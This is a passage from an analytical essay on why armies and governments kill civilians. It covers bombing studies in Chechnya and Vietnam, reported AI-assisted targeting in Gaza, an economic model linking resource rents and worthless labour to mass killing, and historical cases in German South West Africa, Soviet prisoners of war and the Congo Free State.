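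Bombing also made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next score and made further bombing more likely. The planners used a large amount of information about places, but they could not tell from it which people in a hamlet were helping the Viet Cong. Even if they had known, they could not have singled those people out with the bombs of the time.

### How the results could all be true

Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. Lyall counted rebel attacks, while Kocher and colleagues measured control. They point out that rebels may attack little in a village either because they have lost it or because they hold it so firmly that nobody is left to attack. This can't be the whole explanation, because Dell and Querubin found that bombing also increased attacks.

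The rebels in Chechnya and Vietnam also differed. Most Chechen groups had between ten and 25 fighters and operated near their own villages, where relatives and elders could press them to stop. The Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and the support of North Vietnam, so frightened villagers had little influence over them, and they could replace their losses. Violence may suppress a rebellion if it removes fighters faster than new ones join. The number of active rebels in Chechnya fell from at least 10,000 to fewer than 1,000 by 2005, but mass arrests, disappearances and the use of Chechen militias contributed to this as well as shelling.

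The effects of violence could also change over time. Lyall warns against drawing conclusions about the outcome of a war from a 90-day window. Plakoudas cites a RAND Corporation study of 30 insurgencies between 1978 and 2008, which found that mass violence brought military success in the short run but had harmful effects later. A commander who needs a quiet district only until his next posting may therefore choose mass violence even if it makes the war harder to win.

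The Vietnam evidence is stronger, because the rounding of a score is closer to chance than the habits of gunners are. But it concerns one air force fighting an unusually well-organized enemy, and it doesn't show that the Chechen result is wrong. Given both results, it would be unwise to assume that indiscriminate violence always backfires or that it usually works.

### Surveillance and the number of targets

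In the villages Kalyvas studied, a group could learn little about people in areas it did not control. With phone intercepts, drones and large databases, an army can now follow one person in a town that its enemy fully controls, where his theory would predict only indiscriminate violence. The army also depends less on neighbours who are afraid to talk.

An army that can find individuals could kill fewer people, because it no longer has to destroy a street to reach one fighter. It could also go after people it would once have ignored. A force that can find only a hundred commanders runs out of targets once it has attacked them, while one that can find 30,000 ordinary members can continue for months. The number of dead depends on how many people are on the target list, how often the list is wrong and how many bystanders the force is willing to kill along with each target. Better information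 reduces errors, but it may lengthen the list, and it does not determine how many bystanders the force is willing to kill.

### Target selection in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza began after Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel, most of them civilians, on 7 October 2023. Israel had spied on Gaza intensively for years. Aviv Kochavi, the former chief of staff, said in an interview before the war that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system produced 100 in one day during the fighting of 2021.

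In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet *+972 Magazine* on a system called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that it rated nearly every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. A check of several hundred names had found it right about 90 percent of the time. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army often bombed these men at home, and in the first weeks it accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter.

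If these figures are right, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The sources also said that commanders kept demanding more targets, and that the army accepted lower ratings when it ran short of targets. If so, the commanders' demand determined how many people became targets, starting with those rated highest.

The army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who is one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, that analysts examined each target independently, and that its strikes complied with the rules on proportionality.

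Nobody outside the Israeli military has been able to examine the system. The public does not know how many strikes began with a Lavender rating, or how the army defined a militant when it measured the error rate. The evidence for the looser limits on civilian deaths is better. The *New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order issued hours after the Hamas attack allowed officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike on ordinary fighters. It also reported that the army used up much of its pre-war list of vetted targets within days. The army acknowledged changing its rules but said they were lawful.

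In an Associated Press investigation published in February 2025, an Israeli intelligence officer said he had found people wrongly flagged because of a spreadsheet headed "finals" in Arabic, which listed about 1,000 school students sitting exams. He noticed the mistake because he read the file. An officer with 20 seconds for each name would probably not have read it.

In August 2025, *+972 Magazine*, its Hebrew partner Local Call and the *Guardian* reported on a classified Israeli database of about 47,000 named fighters. In May 2025 it listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, about 17 percent of the some 53,000 deaths that Gaza's health ministry had counted by then. The army called the figures incorrect but did not give its own. The database leaves out fighters the army killed but did not identify, so the true share is probably higher. Israeli officials have publicly put the number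 of dead fighters at about 20,000, which would still mean that more than 60 percent of the dead were civilians.

The reports show that an army can know a great deal about individuals and still kill mostly people who were not on its list. The numbers do not show that software increased the death toll. Without it, the army might have run out of targets sooner, or it might have bombed whole districts with even less idea of who was in them. Israel blames the toll on Hamas, which fights from tunnels and buildings among civilians. A UN commission of inquiry rejected the view that the deaths were incidental to fighting Hamas, and concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide, which Israel denies.

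### Information without a reason for restraint

Armies sometimes kill indiscriminately because they cannot tell their enemies from other people. Better information removes that reason, but it doesn't give an army a reason to spare the people it identifies. An army that wants to defeat guerrillas as efficiently as possible may use the information to leave most villagers alone, since killing them would create new enemies, while one that wants the villagers gone can use it to find them.

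The Russian drone operators who hunted residents of Kherson had live video of the people they attacked. In Rwanda in 1994, militiamen at roadblocks could easily check who was Tutsi, because every adult's government identity card recorded whether the holder was Hutu or Tutsi. They asked for the cards and killed people listed as Tutsi.

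## A formal model of mass killing for economic gain

A government that can identify the members of a rival group may still want them alive, because they work and pay taxes. In *Strategic Mass Killings*, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015) model mathematically when rulers would profit from killing them instead. The economists treat mass killing as a decision with losses and gains, whatever hatred the killers express.

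In *The Economics of Conflict and Peace*, Rohner (2017) describes a trade-off for a government that kills or expels part of a minority. The government can keep a larger share of the national income, but that income shrinks because fewer people are producing. If most income comes from work, the government usually loses more than it gains. Oil wells need few local workers, so a massacre reduces income less where oil provides much of it.

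### Two groups and one national income

In the model, two groups live in one country and one of them governs. The country's yearly income comes from people's work and from resources such as oil. The resource income, called rent, stays the same however many people are alive. The rulers can share the country's income with the other group, exploit that group by keeping as much as they can, or kill the group. The other group can accept what it gets or rebel. A rebellion damages the economy.

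A 2014 draft of the paper gives a formula for the simplest case, in which nothing limits the rulers' power. Peace holds as long as the resource rent R stays below a threshold, R*:

R* = (d − bN)(1 − δ) + δbNj

Here N is the total population, Nj is the size of the ruling group, b is what each person produces in a year, and d is the damage a war does. Patience is measured by δ (delta), the weight people give to next year's income compared with this year's. If δ is 0.9, they value 100 next year as much as 90 now, and an income of 1 every year is worth 10 in total. A one-off loss of 50 is then as bad as losing 5 every year, which is why the formula multiplies d by (1 − δ).

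A simplified line of reasoning leads to the same formula. Suppose that the rebels' chance of winning equals their share of the population, and that whoever wins kills the losers. Rebels who win get that year's income minus the damage, R + bN − d. From the next year on they have the rent and their own work, R + bNi, where Ni is their number. Expressed as a yearly income, rebelling is therefore worth

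x = (Ni ÷ N) × [(1 − δ)(R + bN − d) + δ(R + bNi)]

To keep the peace, the rulers must give the other group at least x every year. If they killed the group, they would save x from this year on and lose its output, bNi, from next year on. Killing leaves the rulers no better off as long as x is at most δbNi, and rearranging this condition gives the threshold R*. Above it, the rulers would rather kill the other group than keep paying it. They cannot credibly promise not to, so the other group rebels, and the winner of the war kills the loser.

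In a country of 100 people, with 50 in each group, war damage of 50 and δ at 0.9, R* is 40 if each person produces 1 a year. It falls to 5 if people produce nothing, which would be nearly true in an economy run by machines.

A rent of 30, for example, lies between these two thresholds. When b is 1, the rulers have to pay the other group 40 a year to prevent a rebellion, but its labour is worth 45 to them, so they pay. When b is 0, there is less to fight over and a payment of 12.5 is enough. But the group's labour is now worth nothing to the rulers, so they lose the whole payment and do better by killing the group.

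When b is 0, the formula becomes R* = (1 − δ)d, so only the destruction that a war would cause keeps the peace. Raising d from 50 to 100 would raise the threshold from 5 to 10. If a war did no damage, any rent would make killing profitable.

### Why patience changes the result

Worthless labour does not always make killing more likely. The table gives R* for the same country at three levels of patience.

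| Weight on next year's income (δ) | R* if each person produces 1 | R* if people produce nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 5 |
| 0.67 (two-thirds) | 17 | 17 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 20 |

People's work adds to what the winner of a war can seize in the first year, which makes fighting more attractive. But it also makes killing less profitable, since the dead produce nothing in later years. Productive labour therefore protects people when groups are patient and care mostly about the later years, but makes war more tempting when groups are impatient and care more about what they can seize at once.

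At δ = 0.6 and a rent of 15, for example, a group in a country without productive labour would not rebel, because the war would cost 50 and the country's yearly income is 15. If each person produced 1, the income would be 115, and a winner would have 65 left after the damage. The rulers would have to pay 32.5 a year to prevent a rebellion, which is more than the 30 that the other group's labour is worth to them.

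A weight of 0.6 can be realistic because a round of the model can last longer than a year. Few governments would discount next year that heavily, but if a war takes ten years and people discount the future by 5 percent a year, the weight on the next round is about 0.6. The published article's prediction that low labour productivity makes mass killing more likely holds in this simplest case only if the groups are patient enough or the war is short enough.

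### Rules that force rulers to share

The published article also predicts more mass killing where institutions limit how unequally rulers can divide the rents, even though such limits exist to protect minorities. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010) explain in an earlier version of *Strategic Mass Killings* that if a group's share of the rents depends on its size, rulers can increase their own share by making the group smaller.

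In the example of the country of 100 people, with a rent of 30, δ at 0.9 and each person producing 1, the rulers can keep the peace by paying 40 a year, and the other group's labour is worth 45 to them. If an outside power makes them share the total income of 130 equally, they have to hand over 65 a year. That is more than the labour is worth, so a rule meant to help the other group gives the rulers a reason to kill it.

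The argument depends on an outside power that can enforce sharing but cannot prevent a massacre. Working courts and elections normally protect people's lives as well as their share of public money. The danger is more plausible where foreign governments press a regime to hold elections but clearly do not intend to send troops.

The 2010 version presents Darfur in 2003 as an example. Sudan was becoming an important oil producer, a peace process in the south had raised the prospect of elections, labour productivity was very low, and foreign governments were reluctant to intervene. Death toll estimates range from 70,000 to 400,000. But most of Sudan's oil was outside Darfur, and the government began its campaign there after rebels attacked its forces, so the guerrilla explanation fits the case at least as well.

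Even so, the model is a reason to think about side effects before threatening a regime. In a later chapter, *Incentives and constraints for mass killings*, Morelli (2016) concludes that nobody can judge a threat of intervention, or minimum standards for treating defeated minorities, without considering the country's economy and social divisions.

In the 2010 version, larger groups have more to gain from mass killing, because a small group that killed a much larger one would lose most of the country's workers. If the groups are very unequal, only the larger one is willing to kill, and the smaller one fights harder because it expects to be massacred if it loses. If they are about equal, either both are willing or neither is. The worst outcome occurs when two groups of similar size are both willing to kill, because both fight hard and the winner then massacres the loser.

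### When the weaker group cannot win

In the model, the rulers pay the other group because it might win a war. The argument below extends this reasoning to a group that has no chance of winning, and is not a result from the paper.

Such a group cannot threaten anybody, so the rulers do not have to pay it, however large the rent is, and would save nothing by killing it. If its members produce something, the rulers lose by killing them and will exploit them instead. If they produce nothing, the rulers neither gain nor lose by killing them, and the outcome depends on costs that the model leaves out.

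One of these is the cost of keeping people alive, including food, guards and the land they live on. Another is the cost of killing them, which includes the soldiers' time, the risk that some will refuse, foreign sanctions and any revulsion the rulers feel. At δ = 0.9, killing is cheaper if a year's upkeep costs more than a tenth as much as the killing.

The rulers can also do neither. People whose work is useless to the rulers may still be able to feed themselves from land, in which case keeping them alive costs the rulers little more than the value of that land. If they have no land and the rulers give them nothing, they starve without anybody ordering a massacre.

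It matters whether the group's chance of winning is zero or just small. With a rent of 30 and worthless labour, a group with an even chance must receive 12.5 a year, one with a 10 percent chance 2.5, and one with a 1 percent chance 0.25. The threshold R* stays at 5 in all three cases, so killing is still profitable in the model, but as the chance of winning falls, the gain becomes so small that modest costs of killing would outweigh it. Rulers may also worry that a group that is helpless today could find a foreign ally in ten years, which gives them a reason to act while it is still weak.

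### Rivals within one state

The model is about groups that share a state and its budget. In the 2010 version, Esteban and colleagues report mass killings in 50 of 152 civil wars between 1960 and 2000, but in none of the 23 interstate wars of those years. They mention one interstate war since 1945 that did involve mass killing, the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, which had much in common with a civil war.

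In the model, civil wars differ from wars between countries in who has a claim on the income. The people of a defeated country have no right to the winner's budget, so the winner does not get richer by killing them. The losers of a civil war stay in the country and can demand schools, jobs and part of the oil money.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. There were only 23 interstate wars, many of them short. Guerrillas also play a smaller part in such wars, which could produce the same contrast. The period leaves out the Second World War, in which several states killed foreign civilians in enormous numbers. But because annexation turns the inhabitants from foreigners into claimants, the reasoning does suggest an economic motive for removing them from annexed land.

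According to Hoeffler (2016), in *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities*, about 93 percent of mass atrocities (genocides and other mass killings, whatever their motive) between 1900 and 2013 took place during civil wars. The model fits this pattern, but so do the theories about guerrillas.

### Oil, income and timber

Esteban and his co-authors tested the model on countries around the world from 1960 to 2007. In the 2014 draft, the estimated risk of mass killing in a given year was 3.3 percent for a country without oil and 5.9 percent for a country whose oil production equalled 75 percent of its GDP. The link with oil held up when they changed the details of the analysis.

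Countries with a higher income per head had less mass killing, as the model predicts if income is a fair measure of labour productivity. This result was less robust than the one for oil. Timber had no effect, perhaps because logging takes more workers than pumping oil and leaves a smaller rent.

The figures may have changed before publication, but the published article also finds that oil, gas and diamonds matter, both for countries and for individual ethnic groups. Hoeffler, summarising the published results, reports that income per head and trade are also statistically significant, and that ethnic groups are more at risk if their homeland has good soil. The soil finding fits the model if the rulers can give the land to supporters who will farm it.

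The increase from 3.3 to 5.9 percent is large in relative terms, but few countries come close to 75 percent. Even for those that do, the estimate implies no mass killing in about 94 of every 100 years. Kuwait and Qatar have lived mainly off oil and gas for decades without a mass killing of their citizens. Their governments have used much of the money to keep citizens content, which is the peaceful outcome in the model.

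Other studies disagree about whether natural resources make genocide more likely. Hoeffler compares two that cover nearly the same years and use the same list of genocides. Marie Besançon found some evidence that income from natural resources raises the risk, while José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol found none. They did find that genocide is more likely in countries polarized between large ethnic groups, which the model also predicts.

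The evidence on income is just as mixed. William Easterly, Roberta Gatti and Sergio Kurlat examined mass killings between 1820 and 1998 and found fewer and smaller ones in richer countries. In the 2010 version, however, Esteban and his co-authors cite the same study as showing that the risk is highest at middle incomes. Rudolph Rummel, who counted people killed by governments, found no significant effect of income. Easterly's team had argued that the effect could go either way, because development makes killing more costly but also gives governments better technology and organization for it.

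Income per head is also a poor measure of the variable in the model. It includes oil revenue, and richer countries tend to have better courts and bureaucracies. Killing makes countries poorer, so poverty may be partly a result of the killing. For reasons like these, Hoeffler calls the factors in these studies correlates rather than causes.

The finding on oil has a similar weakness, since oil can lead to killing for reasons unrelated to the value of labour. Rohner describes several ways oil makes war more likely. It gives armed groups something to capture and pays for their weapons. Governments with oil do not need to build a tax system, so their states stay weak. If the wells are in a minority's homeland, the minority may want to break away. The 2015 analysis accounts for civil war, which removes part of the problem, but oil may also make civil wars longer or more brutal.

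The Iraqi government, for example, killed at least 50,000 Kurds in the Anfal campaign of 1988. It had spent years moving Kurds out of the oil region around Kirkuk and bringing in Arabs, as the economic model would predict. But it was also fighting Kurdish guerrillas who had sided with Iran in its war with Iraq. The campaign therefore fits three of the candidate causes, and a regression that includes oil cannot separate them.

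Research within single countries comes closer to testing the distinction between labour and rents. Rohner cites a study of Colombia by Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas, who compared coffee, which takes many workers, with oil, which takes few. When the price of coffee fell, violence increased in the districts that grew it, because wages fell and people had less to lose by fighting, whereas violence in oil-producing districts increased when the price of oil rose. The study covers armed conflict in general, so it supports the model's treatment of labour and rents more than its explanation of massacres.

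### Looting and the recruits it attracts

In the model, a whole group profits from mass killing because fewer people share the national income. Soldiers can also profit directly by robbing the people they attack. Soldiers can loot only victims who own something, but their gain does not depend on what those victims could have produced later.

In 2002, Jean-Paul Azam and Anke Hoeffler asked whether armies in African civil wars attack civilians for loot or for military reasons, such as driving people away from areas that support the enemy. Their data on refugees fitted the military explanation better. Looting was common in these wars, but it seems more often to have been a by-product of the violence than the reason for it.

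Loot can still influence who joins an armed group and how its members behave. Hoeffler cites the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein, who distinguishes activist from opportunistic rebellions. Activist rebels have few resources and recruit through shared beliefs and local ties, which help them keep discipline. Opportunistic rebels have money from foreign sponsors or natural resources. They attract recruits who want quick rewards, which their leaders let them take from civilians. These groups can also risk angering villagers, because they do not depend on them for food.

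Two of Weinstein's cases are the National Resistance Army in Uganda and Renamo in Mozambique. The National Resistance Army began with a few dozen men and had to win over farmers. Renamo had support from Rhodesia and then South Africa, and was far more brutal towards civilians. The two groups differed in more than money, since Renamo's sponsors wanted to wreck Mozambique's economy and had little reason to ask for restraint. Activist rebellions can also become opportunistic as fighters with weaker convictions join.

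Weinstein expects the most abuse from well-supplied groups. This can be true alongside the finding that rebels kill more civilians after they lose battles, though the two seem to conflict. A poor group that has just lost its supplies may rob villagers because it has to, and a rich group may do so because nothing stops it.

Governments also use loot as pay. Hoeffler cites John Mueller's finding that leaders in Bosnia and Rwanda had trouble getting regular soldiers to kill civilians and relied on small bands of thugs, some of them released from prison. According to another study of Rwanda, about 10 percent of the killers were responsible for 83 percent of the deaths. The prospect of taking a house or a herd of cattle may have motivated such men more than any plan for the country.

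The economists Catherine André and Jean-Philippe Platteau had surveyed a community in northwestern Rwanda before the genocide of 1994. Only one resident was Tutsi, yet about 5 percent of the population died. Many of the victims were Hutu who owned more land than their neighbours or whom others had called troublemakers. The national campaign against the Tutsi let people there take land and settle old quarrels, but greed for land cannot explain why the campaign began.

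### What the economic accounts leave open

The model does not explain why rulers kill people when they could expel them. Esteban and colleagues treat killing and expulsion as equivalent because both reduce the number of claimants, and they leave the choice between them as a separate question. Expulsion usually takes fewer resources and brings less condemnation, so an economic motive explains the removal of a group better than it explains the killing of its members.

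The model also treats each group as a single decision-maker, which excludes killing within a group. Yet every supporter of the government also claims a share of the oil money, so if labour were worthless, a small circle of rulers would gain by killing most of its own group. Real rulers need their supporters' help to stay in power, and may feel loyal to them.

Some governments have killed on a huge scale despite overwhelming economic reasons not to. Between 1975 and 1979, the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia, caused the deaths of 1.5 to 2 million of the country's roughly 8 million people. Cambodia had almost no resource rents and lived off rice that people grew largely by hand. Rulers who valued labour as the model assumes would have kept those people alive.

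## The value of labour in historical mass killings

The Khmer Rouge killed people whose work they needed, but other regimes kept people alive because they wanted workers. In some European colonies, officials openly debated whether to kill the inhabitants or put them to work.

The best-known account of why colonies differed is *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (Wolfe, 2006), which contrasts colonizers who wanted the inhabitants' labour with settlers who wanted their land. A mine owner needs the inhabitants alive and working, while a settler who wants to farm a valley needs the people living there to give it up.

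Wolfe calls this second aim elimination and distinguishes it from genocide, because a native society can lose its land without anybody dying. Elimination includes massacre and expulsion, but also taking children from their parents, splitting communal land into private plots, and encouraging intermarriage until the state stops counting the descendants as native. Wolfe's main example is the United States. Any African ancestry made a person Black, which under slavery gave slaveholders more workers. But Native Americans who married outsiders could have descendants who no longer counted as Indian, which left fewer people with a claim to the land.

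The contrast is less clear in practice. Many settlers wanted both the land and the labour. Wolfe (2013) writes that newly arrived colonists generally try to persuade the natives to work for them, and that Spanish mines in the Andes and the Australian cattle industry relied on native labour. Colonists who failed to get native workers often brought in enslaved Africans, convicts or contract labourers. The value of native people's work therefore gave them little protection where colonists could easily replace it.

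### German South West Africa, 1904 to 1908

Germany took control of what is now Namibia in 1884. *Planning Frenzy* (Zimmerer, 2024) describes how a small group of officials planned a settler colony in which Africans would be cheap, closely supervised workers. The territory had at most 250,000 inhabitants, so workers were scarce. Zimmerer argues that in this system a person's economic value to the occupiers determined their right to live.

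In January 1904 the Herero, a cattle-herding people in the centre of the colony, rose against German rule and killed more than 100 settlers and soldiers. Some colonists called for their extermination. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, wanted to end the Herero's political independence but keep the people alive. He told Berlin in February that extermination would be a serious economic mistake, because the colony needed the Herero as cattle breeders and especially as labourers. The political scientist Mahmood Mamdani thinks colonial officials opposed annihilation largely for this reason.

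The German government put General Lothar von Trotha in command. In August he defeated the Herero at Hamakari, and they fled into the Omaheke, a dry region to the east. German troops pursued them and occupied the waterholes. On 2 October Trotha announced that his soldiers would shoot every Herero within the German borders, armed or unarmed. The soldiers would no longer take in women and children, but would drive them away or fire at them.

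Trotha knew the economic argument and rejected it. Two days after the order, he wrote to the general staff that Governor Leutwein and other experienced colonists wanted to negotiate because they thought the colony needed Herero labour. Trotha believed that the Herero had to be destroyed as a nation, and he described the uprising as the beginning of a racial struggle. He also wrote that prisoners would infect his troops and use up their food and water. Leutwein was the official who most wanted to keep the workers, but by then he had no authority over the army and could not protect them.

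In November the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, urged the Kaiser to withdraw the order. He argued that extermination was un-Christian, impossible to carry out, harmful to the colony's economy and bad for Germany's reputation. The chief of the general staff, Alfred von Schlieffen, sympathized with Trotha's aim but doubted that he could achieve it. According to South African History Online, on 9 December the Kaiser gave instructions to rescind the order. By then, many thousands of Herero had died of thirst and hunger. Labour was one of several arguments against the order, and nobody can tell whether it was decisive.

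Gewald (1995), in *The issue of forced labour in the 'Onjembo'* (the Herero name for the war), reports that settlers asked commanders for prisoners to use as forced labour early in the war, even before the battle at Hamakari. The chancellor recommended putting Herero who surrendered into guarded camps and making them work. The army and private businesses both used their labour, for example to build railways.

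The army counted 7,682 deaths among about 17,000 prisoners between October 1904 and March 1907, or roughly 45 percent. The worst camp was on Shark Island, which was cold and windy and lay off the southern coast. The army sent about 1,800 prisoners there in September 1906, most of them Nama, a people from the south who had joined the war in October 1904. More than 1,000 were dead by the following April, and few of the survivors were fit to work.

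The Germans had a clear economic reason to feed these people, but they also wanted to punish them and make another uprising impossible. Hans Tecklenburg, an official whom Zimmerer identifies as one of the planners of the labour system, argued in 1905 that the more the Herero suffered, the less later generations would want to rebel. Anyone who used prisoner labour could also treat the prisoners as replaceable in the short run, because more Herero were still coming out of the desert. This later left the colony short of workers for the farms that Germany had confiscated, and employers had to recruit in the north, which Germany had never conquered. When the government closed the camps in 1908, it subjected the survivors to strict labour and pass laws.

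*Lothar von Trotha's Extermination Order (October 2, 1904)*, from German History in Documents and Images, gives an estimate that 80 percent of the Herero died. The exact share is uncertain because, as Zimmerer notes, the prewar population figures are based on missionaries' rough estimates from the 1870s.

Most historians call the killing genocide, as the German government has done since 2021. The Namibian archivist Brigitte Lau disputed the term, and other writers have denied that the extermination order existed or played down its importance. *The great General of the Kaiser* answers them with the authentic text of the order, which is in the Botswana National Archives.

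Historians also disagree about the camps. *Imperial Germany and the Herero of Southern Africa* describes at least two of them as death camps. The American historian Isabel Hull attributes the deaths more to the German army's habits, such as pursuing total victory and neglecting supplies, than to a plan to kill prisoners. If she is right, many of the imprisoned workers died because the army had never learned to look after people it did not need for fighting.

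### Soviet prisoners of war in German hands

Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. *Soviet prisoners of war*, from the Munich documentation centre NSDOKU, reports that 3.35 million Soviet soldiers were captured within half a year and that 2 million prisoners died within months. Most died of hunger, disease and cold.

The famine followed from German food policy. Many Nazi leaders believed that hunger at home had cost Germany the First World War, and were determined to keep German civilians fed this time. They planned to feed the army from Soviet land and send the rest of the surplus food to Germany. Senior officials accepted that many millions of people in the Soviet Union would starve as a result, according to the minutes of their meeting on 2 May 1941.

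At first, these planners saw little value in the prisoners' labour because they expected to win within months, after which German soldiers would return to their jobs. Hitler also opposed bringing large numbers of Soviet prisoners to Germany because he feared they would spread communism.

By the autumn the war was clearly going to last longer, and Germany was short of workers. On 31 October Hitler ordered the large-scale use of Soviet prisoners in the war economy. But the army had cut rations ten days earlier, most deeply for prisoners who were not working. On 13 November its quartermaster general, Eduard Wagner, told other officers that prisoners in the camps who did not work were to starve.

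The demand for labour put these men in further danger. The military history blog Weapons and Warfare describes how the Germans separated prisoners they considered "unfit for work" and greatly reduced their diets. Because hunger made men unfit, the policy kept increasing the number who were starved. The blog gives an average of 15,000 deaths a day between September and December 1941.

In February 1942 Werner Mansfeld, a senior official responsible for labour, complained that 3.9 million Soviet prisoners had been available and only 1.1 million were left. He blamed the labour shortage on the failure to use them in time.

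Relief measures had begun in December, but deaths did not fall substantially until the spring. According to NSDOKU, more than a million prisoners died from hard labour later in the war. Spread over the three years from spring 1942, that is roughly 1,000 deaths a day, compared with 15,000 a day in the autumn of 1941. Each prisoner's risk of dying fell less sharply, because far fewer prisoners were left.

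Better rations for workers probably saved many lives, but they were not the only reason for the drop in the death rate. The weather became warmer, the camps were less crowded, and the weakest men had already died. Later events also suggest that demand for labour did not reliably keep prisoners alive. USHMM, the Holocaust museum in Washington, notes that death rates soared again in 1943 and 1944 from starvation and disease, while the prisoners were doing heavy work in mines, construction and agriculture. Germany needed workers at least as badly then as in 1942, but it was also deporting millions of civilians from occupied countries to work, so employers could replace some of the prisoners who died.

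Historians estimate that about 2.5 to 3.3 million prisoners died. They also disagree about whether the deaths were intended. Christian Streit, whose 1978 book made the deaths widely known in Germany, held the army's leaders responsible and saw the starvation as a consequence of a war of extermination. Other historians emphasize that the army was unprepared for so many prisoners and could barely supply its own troops. Christian Gerlach argues that the decisive step was the choice in the autumn of 1941 to let prisoners who could not work starve. Poor planning can explain much of the hunger that summer, but not Wagner's statement.

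The SS killed millions of Jews in occupied Poland in 1942, despite a severe labour shortage. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum contrasts this with German policy towards Soviet prisoners, whose conditions the government improved that same year because it needed workers.

### The Congo Free State

King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his own colony from 1885 to 1908. The state had little capital, and Leopold wanted the colony to pay for his imperial projects (Roes, 2010, *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*). When world demand for rubber surged in the 1890s, the state claimed most of the forests where wild rubber grew and leased large areas to companies in which it held a financial interest. Villagers had to collect rubber as a tax.

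In the territory of Abir, one of these companies, the local agent listed the men in each village and demanded four kilos of dry rubber from each man every fortnight. Armed sentries lived in the villages at the inhabitants' expense and flogged, imprisoned or shot men who fell behind. Each company post had about 80 men with modern rifles to punish whole villages. Missing a quota usually led to beatings and hostage-taking, and missing it repeatedly could lead to an expedition that massacred people and burned their crops and houses. By the turn of the century, the state was running sizeable surpluses instead of deficits.

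In the Congo, the combined value of the villagers' labour was a reason to kill some of them, because people produced rubber only under threat. When the company shot a man, it lost the four kilos of rubber he produced each fortnight, but his death could frighten a hundred others into spending more days collecting rubber in the forest. The economic model of mass killing leaves out this motive because it assumes that rulers receive the output of everyone they leave alive.

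The agents also had little incentive to keep the population alive in the long term, because their pay depended partly on how much rubber they collected and most expected to leave after a few years. As wild rubber grew scarce, quotas became harder to meet, so villagers risked punishment even if they worked as hard as before (Lowes and Montero 2016, *Blood Rubber*). In some areas the system ended only when the rubber had run out, much of the population was dead and the survivors were resisting desperately.

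The number of deaths is heavily disputed. In a VoxEU article, Lowes and Montero cite an estimate by Adam Hochschild and Jan Vansina of 10 million deaths between 1880 and 1920, about half the population. Other historians object that there was no reliable count of the population at the start and that epidemics of sleeping sickness and smallpox killed many of the victims. Roes agrees that no firm total is possible. But he links the epidemics to the state's rule, because the diseases spread along its transport routes and forced labour left people exhausted and malnourished.

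Roes also doubts that the demand for rubber is a sufficient explanation, because the population crisis was not confined to the rubber areas. Military columns lived by plundering the places they passed through, and officials elsewhere seized food and forced people to work as porters. In his account, the violence had many causes, and soldiers, company agents and African allies of the state all had their own reasons for it. His objection limits how much of the death toll rubber can explain, but it does not contradict the account of quotas and punishments.

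Hochschild wrote that the deaths in Leopold's Congo were not, strictly speaking, genocide. According to *The Crime of the Congo* (2023), historians have argued about this ever since. Those who reject the term usually argue that Leopold wanted rubber and had no plan to destroy a people. Evidently, a regime that depends completely on people's work can cause mass deaths without such a plan.

Belgium took over the colony in 1908 and announced a break with the past. In *After Red Rubber*, Van Oost and Henriet quote the campaigner E. D. Morel, who said there had been "no change whatsoever". The government replaced the labour tax in stages with taxes paid in money, and forced rubber collection continued after 1908 in some regions, such as the Kasai.

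### Separating the value of labour from other causes

Germany's treatment of Soviet prisoners comes closest to a test, within a single case, of whether the value of labour matters, because that value rose while the captors and the prisoners' nationality stayed the same. But the season, the food supply and the number of prisoners also changed. Comparing workers with non-workers in the same camp would not solve this problem, because the Germans chose the healthiest men for work, and these men were more likely to survive anyway.

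Better evidence would come from a change in the value of labour that was unrelated to hatred, military danger or hunger, such as the rise in rubber prices in the 1890s. If researchers had records of deaths for each district of the Congo, they could compare districts with and without wild rubber before and after the rise. A larger increase in deaths in the rubber districts would suggest that the higher value of labour had caused more deaths. But nobody kept such records, and officials seldom reported how many people their punitive expeditions killed.

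*Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, by Lowes and Montero, compares villages just inside and just outside the borders of the rubber concessions in the north of the Congo. The borders were arbitrary, so the villages should originally have been similar, which makes this comparison also close to a random experiment. Today the people inside have significantly worse education, health and wealth. This is good evidence that the concessions did lasting harm, but the study does not measure killings. It also compares places under different forms of rule, and does not show what happens when the same ruler comes to need workers more.

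In *Negative Shocks and Mass Persecutions* (2019), the economists Remi Jedwab, Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama tested more directly whether economic usefulness protects people. They studied attacks on Jews in European towns during the Black Death of the 14th century, when many Christians accused Jews of spreading the plague. Towns where the plague killed a larger share of the population were less likely to persecute their Jews, and so were towns where Jews provided specialized services such as moneylending. The first result is fairly convincing because the severity of the plague depended largely on chance, although badly hit towns may also have been too disorganized to carry out a persecution. They think survivors of a severe plague needed the remaining Jews more. That protection came from skills that few other people in the town had, whereas the rulers of South West Africa and the Congo mostly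 wanted unskilled work and could often replace a worker with someone from another village.

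## Ideology and the beliefs of leaders

Governor Leutwein and General Trotha faced the same Herero uprising in 1904, but only Trotha wanted to destroy the Herero as a nation. He would not have to run the colony afterwards, which made it easier for him to ignore its economy. But his letters suggest the two men also disagreed about what kind of enemy the Herero were.

The main rival to strategic accounts of mass killing is the view that leaders with similar military problems choose differently because they have different beliefs about who is a threat and who belongs to the nation.

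### Exclusionary ideology as a warning sign

Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, asked why some civil wars and collapses of government lead to genocide but most do not. She compared 35 crises between 1955 and 1997 that led to genocide with 91 that did not. She counted as genocide any sustained policy by a government or rival authority that aimed to destroy an ethnic or political group, in whole or in part. She set no minimum number of deaths, so the killing of about 900 Baha'is in Iran is included.

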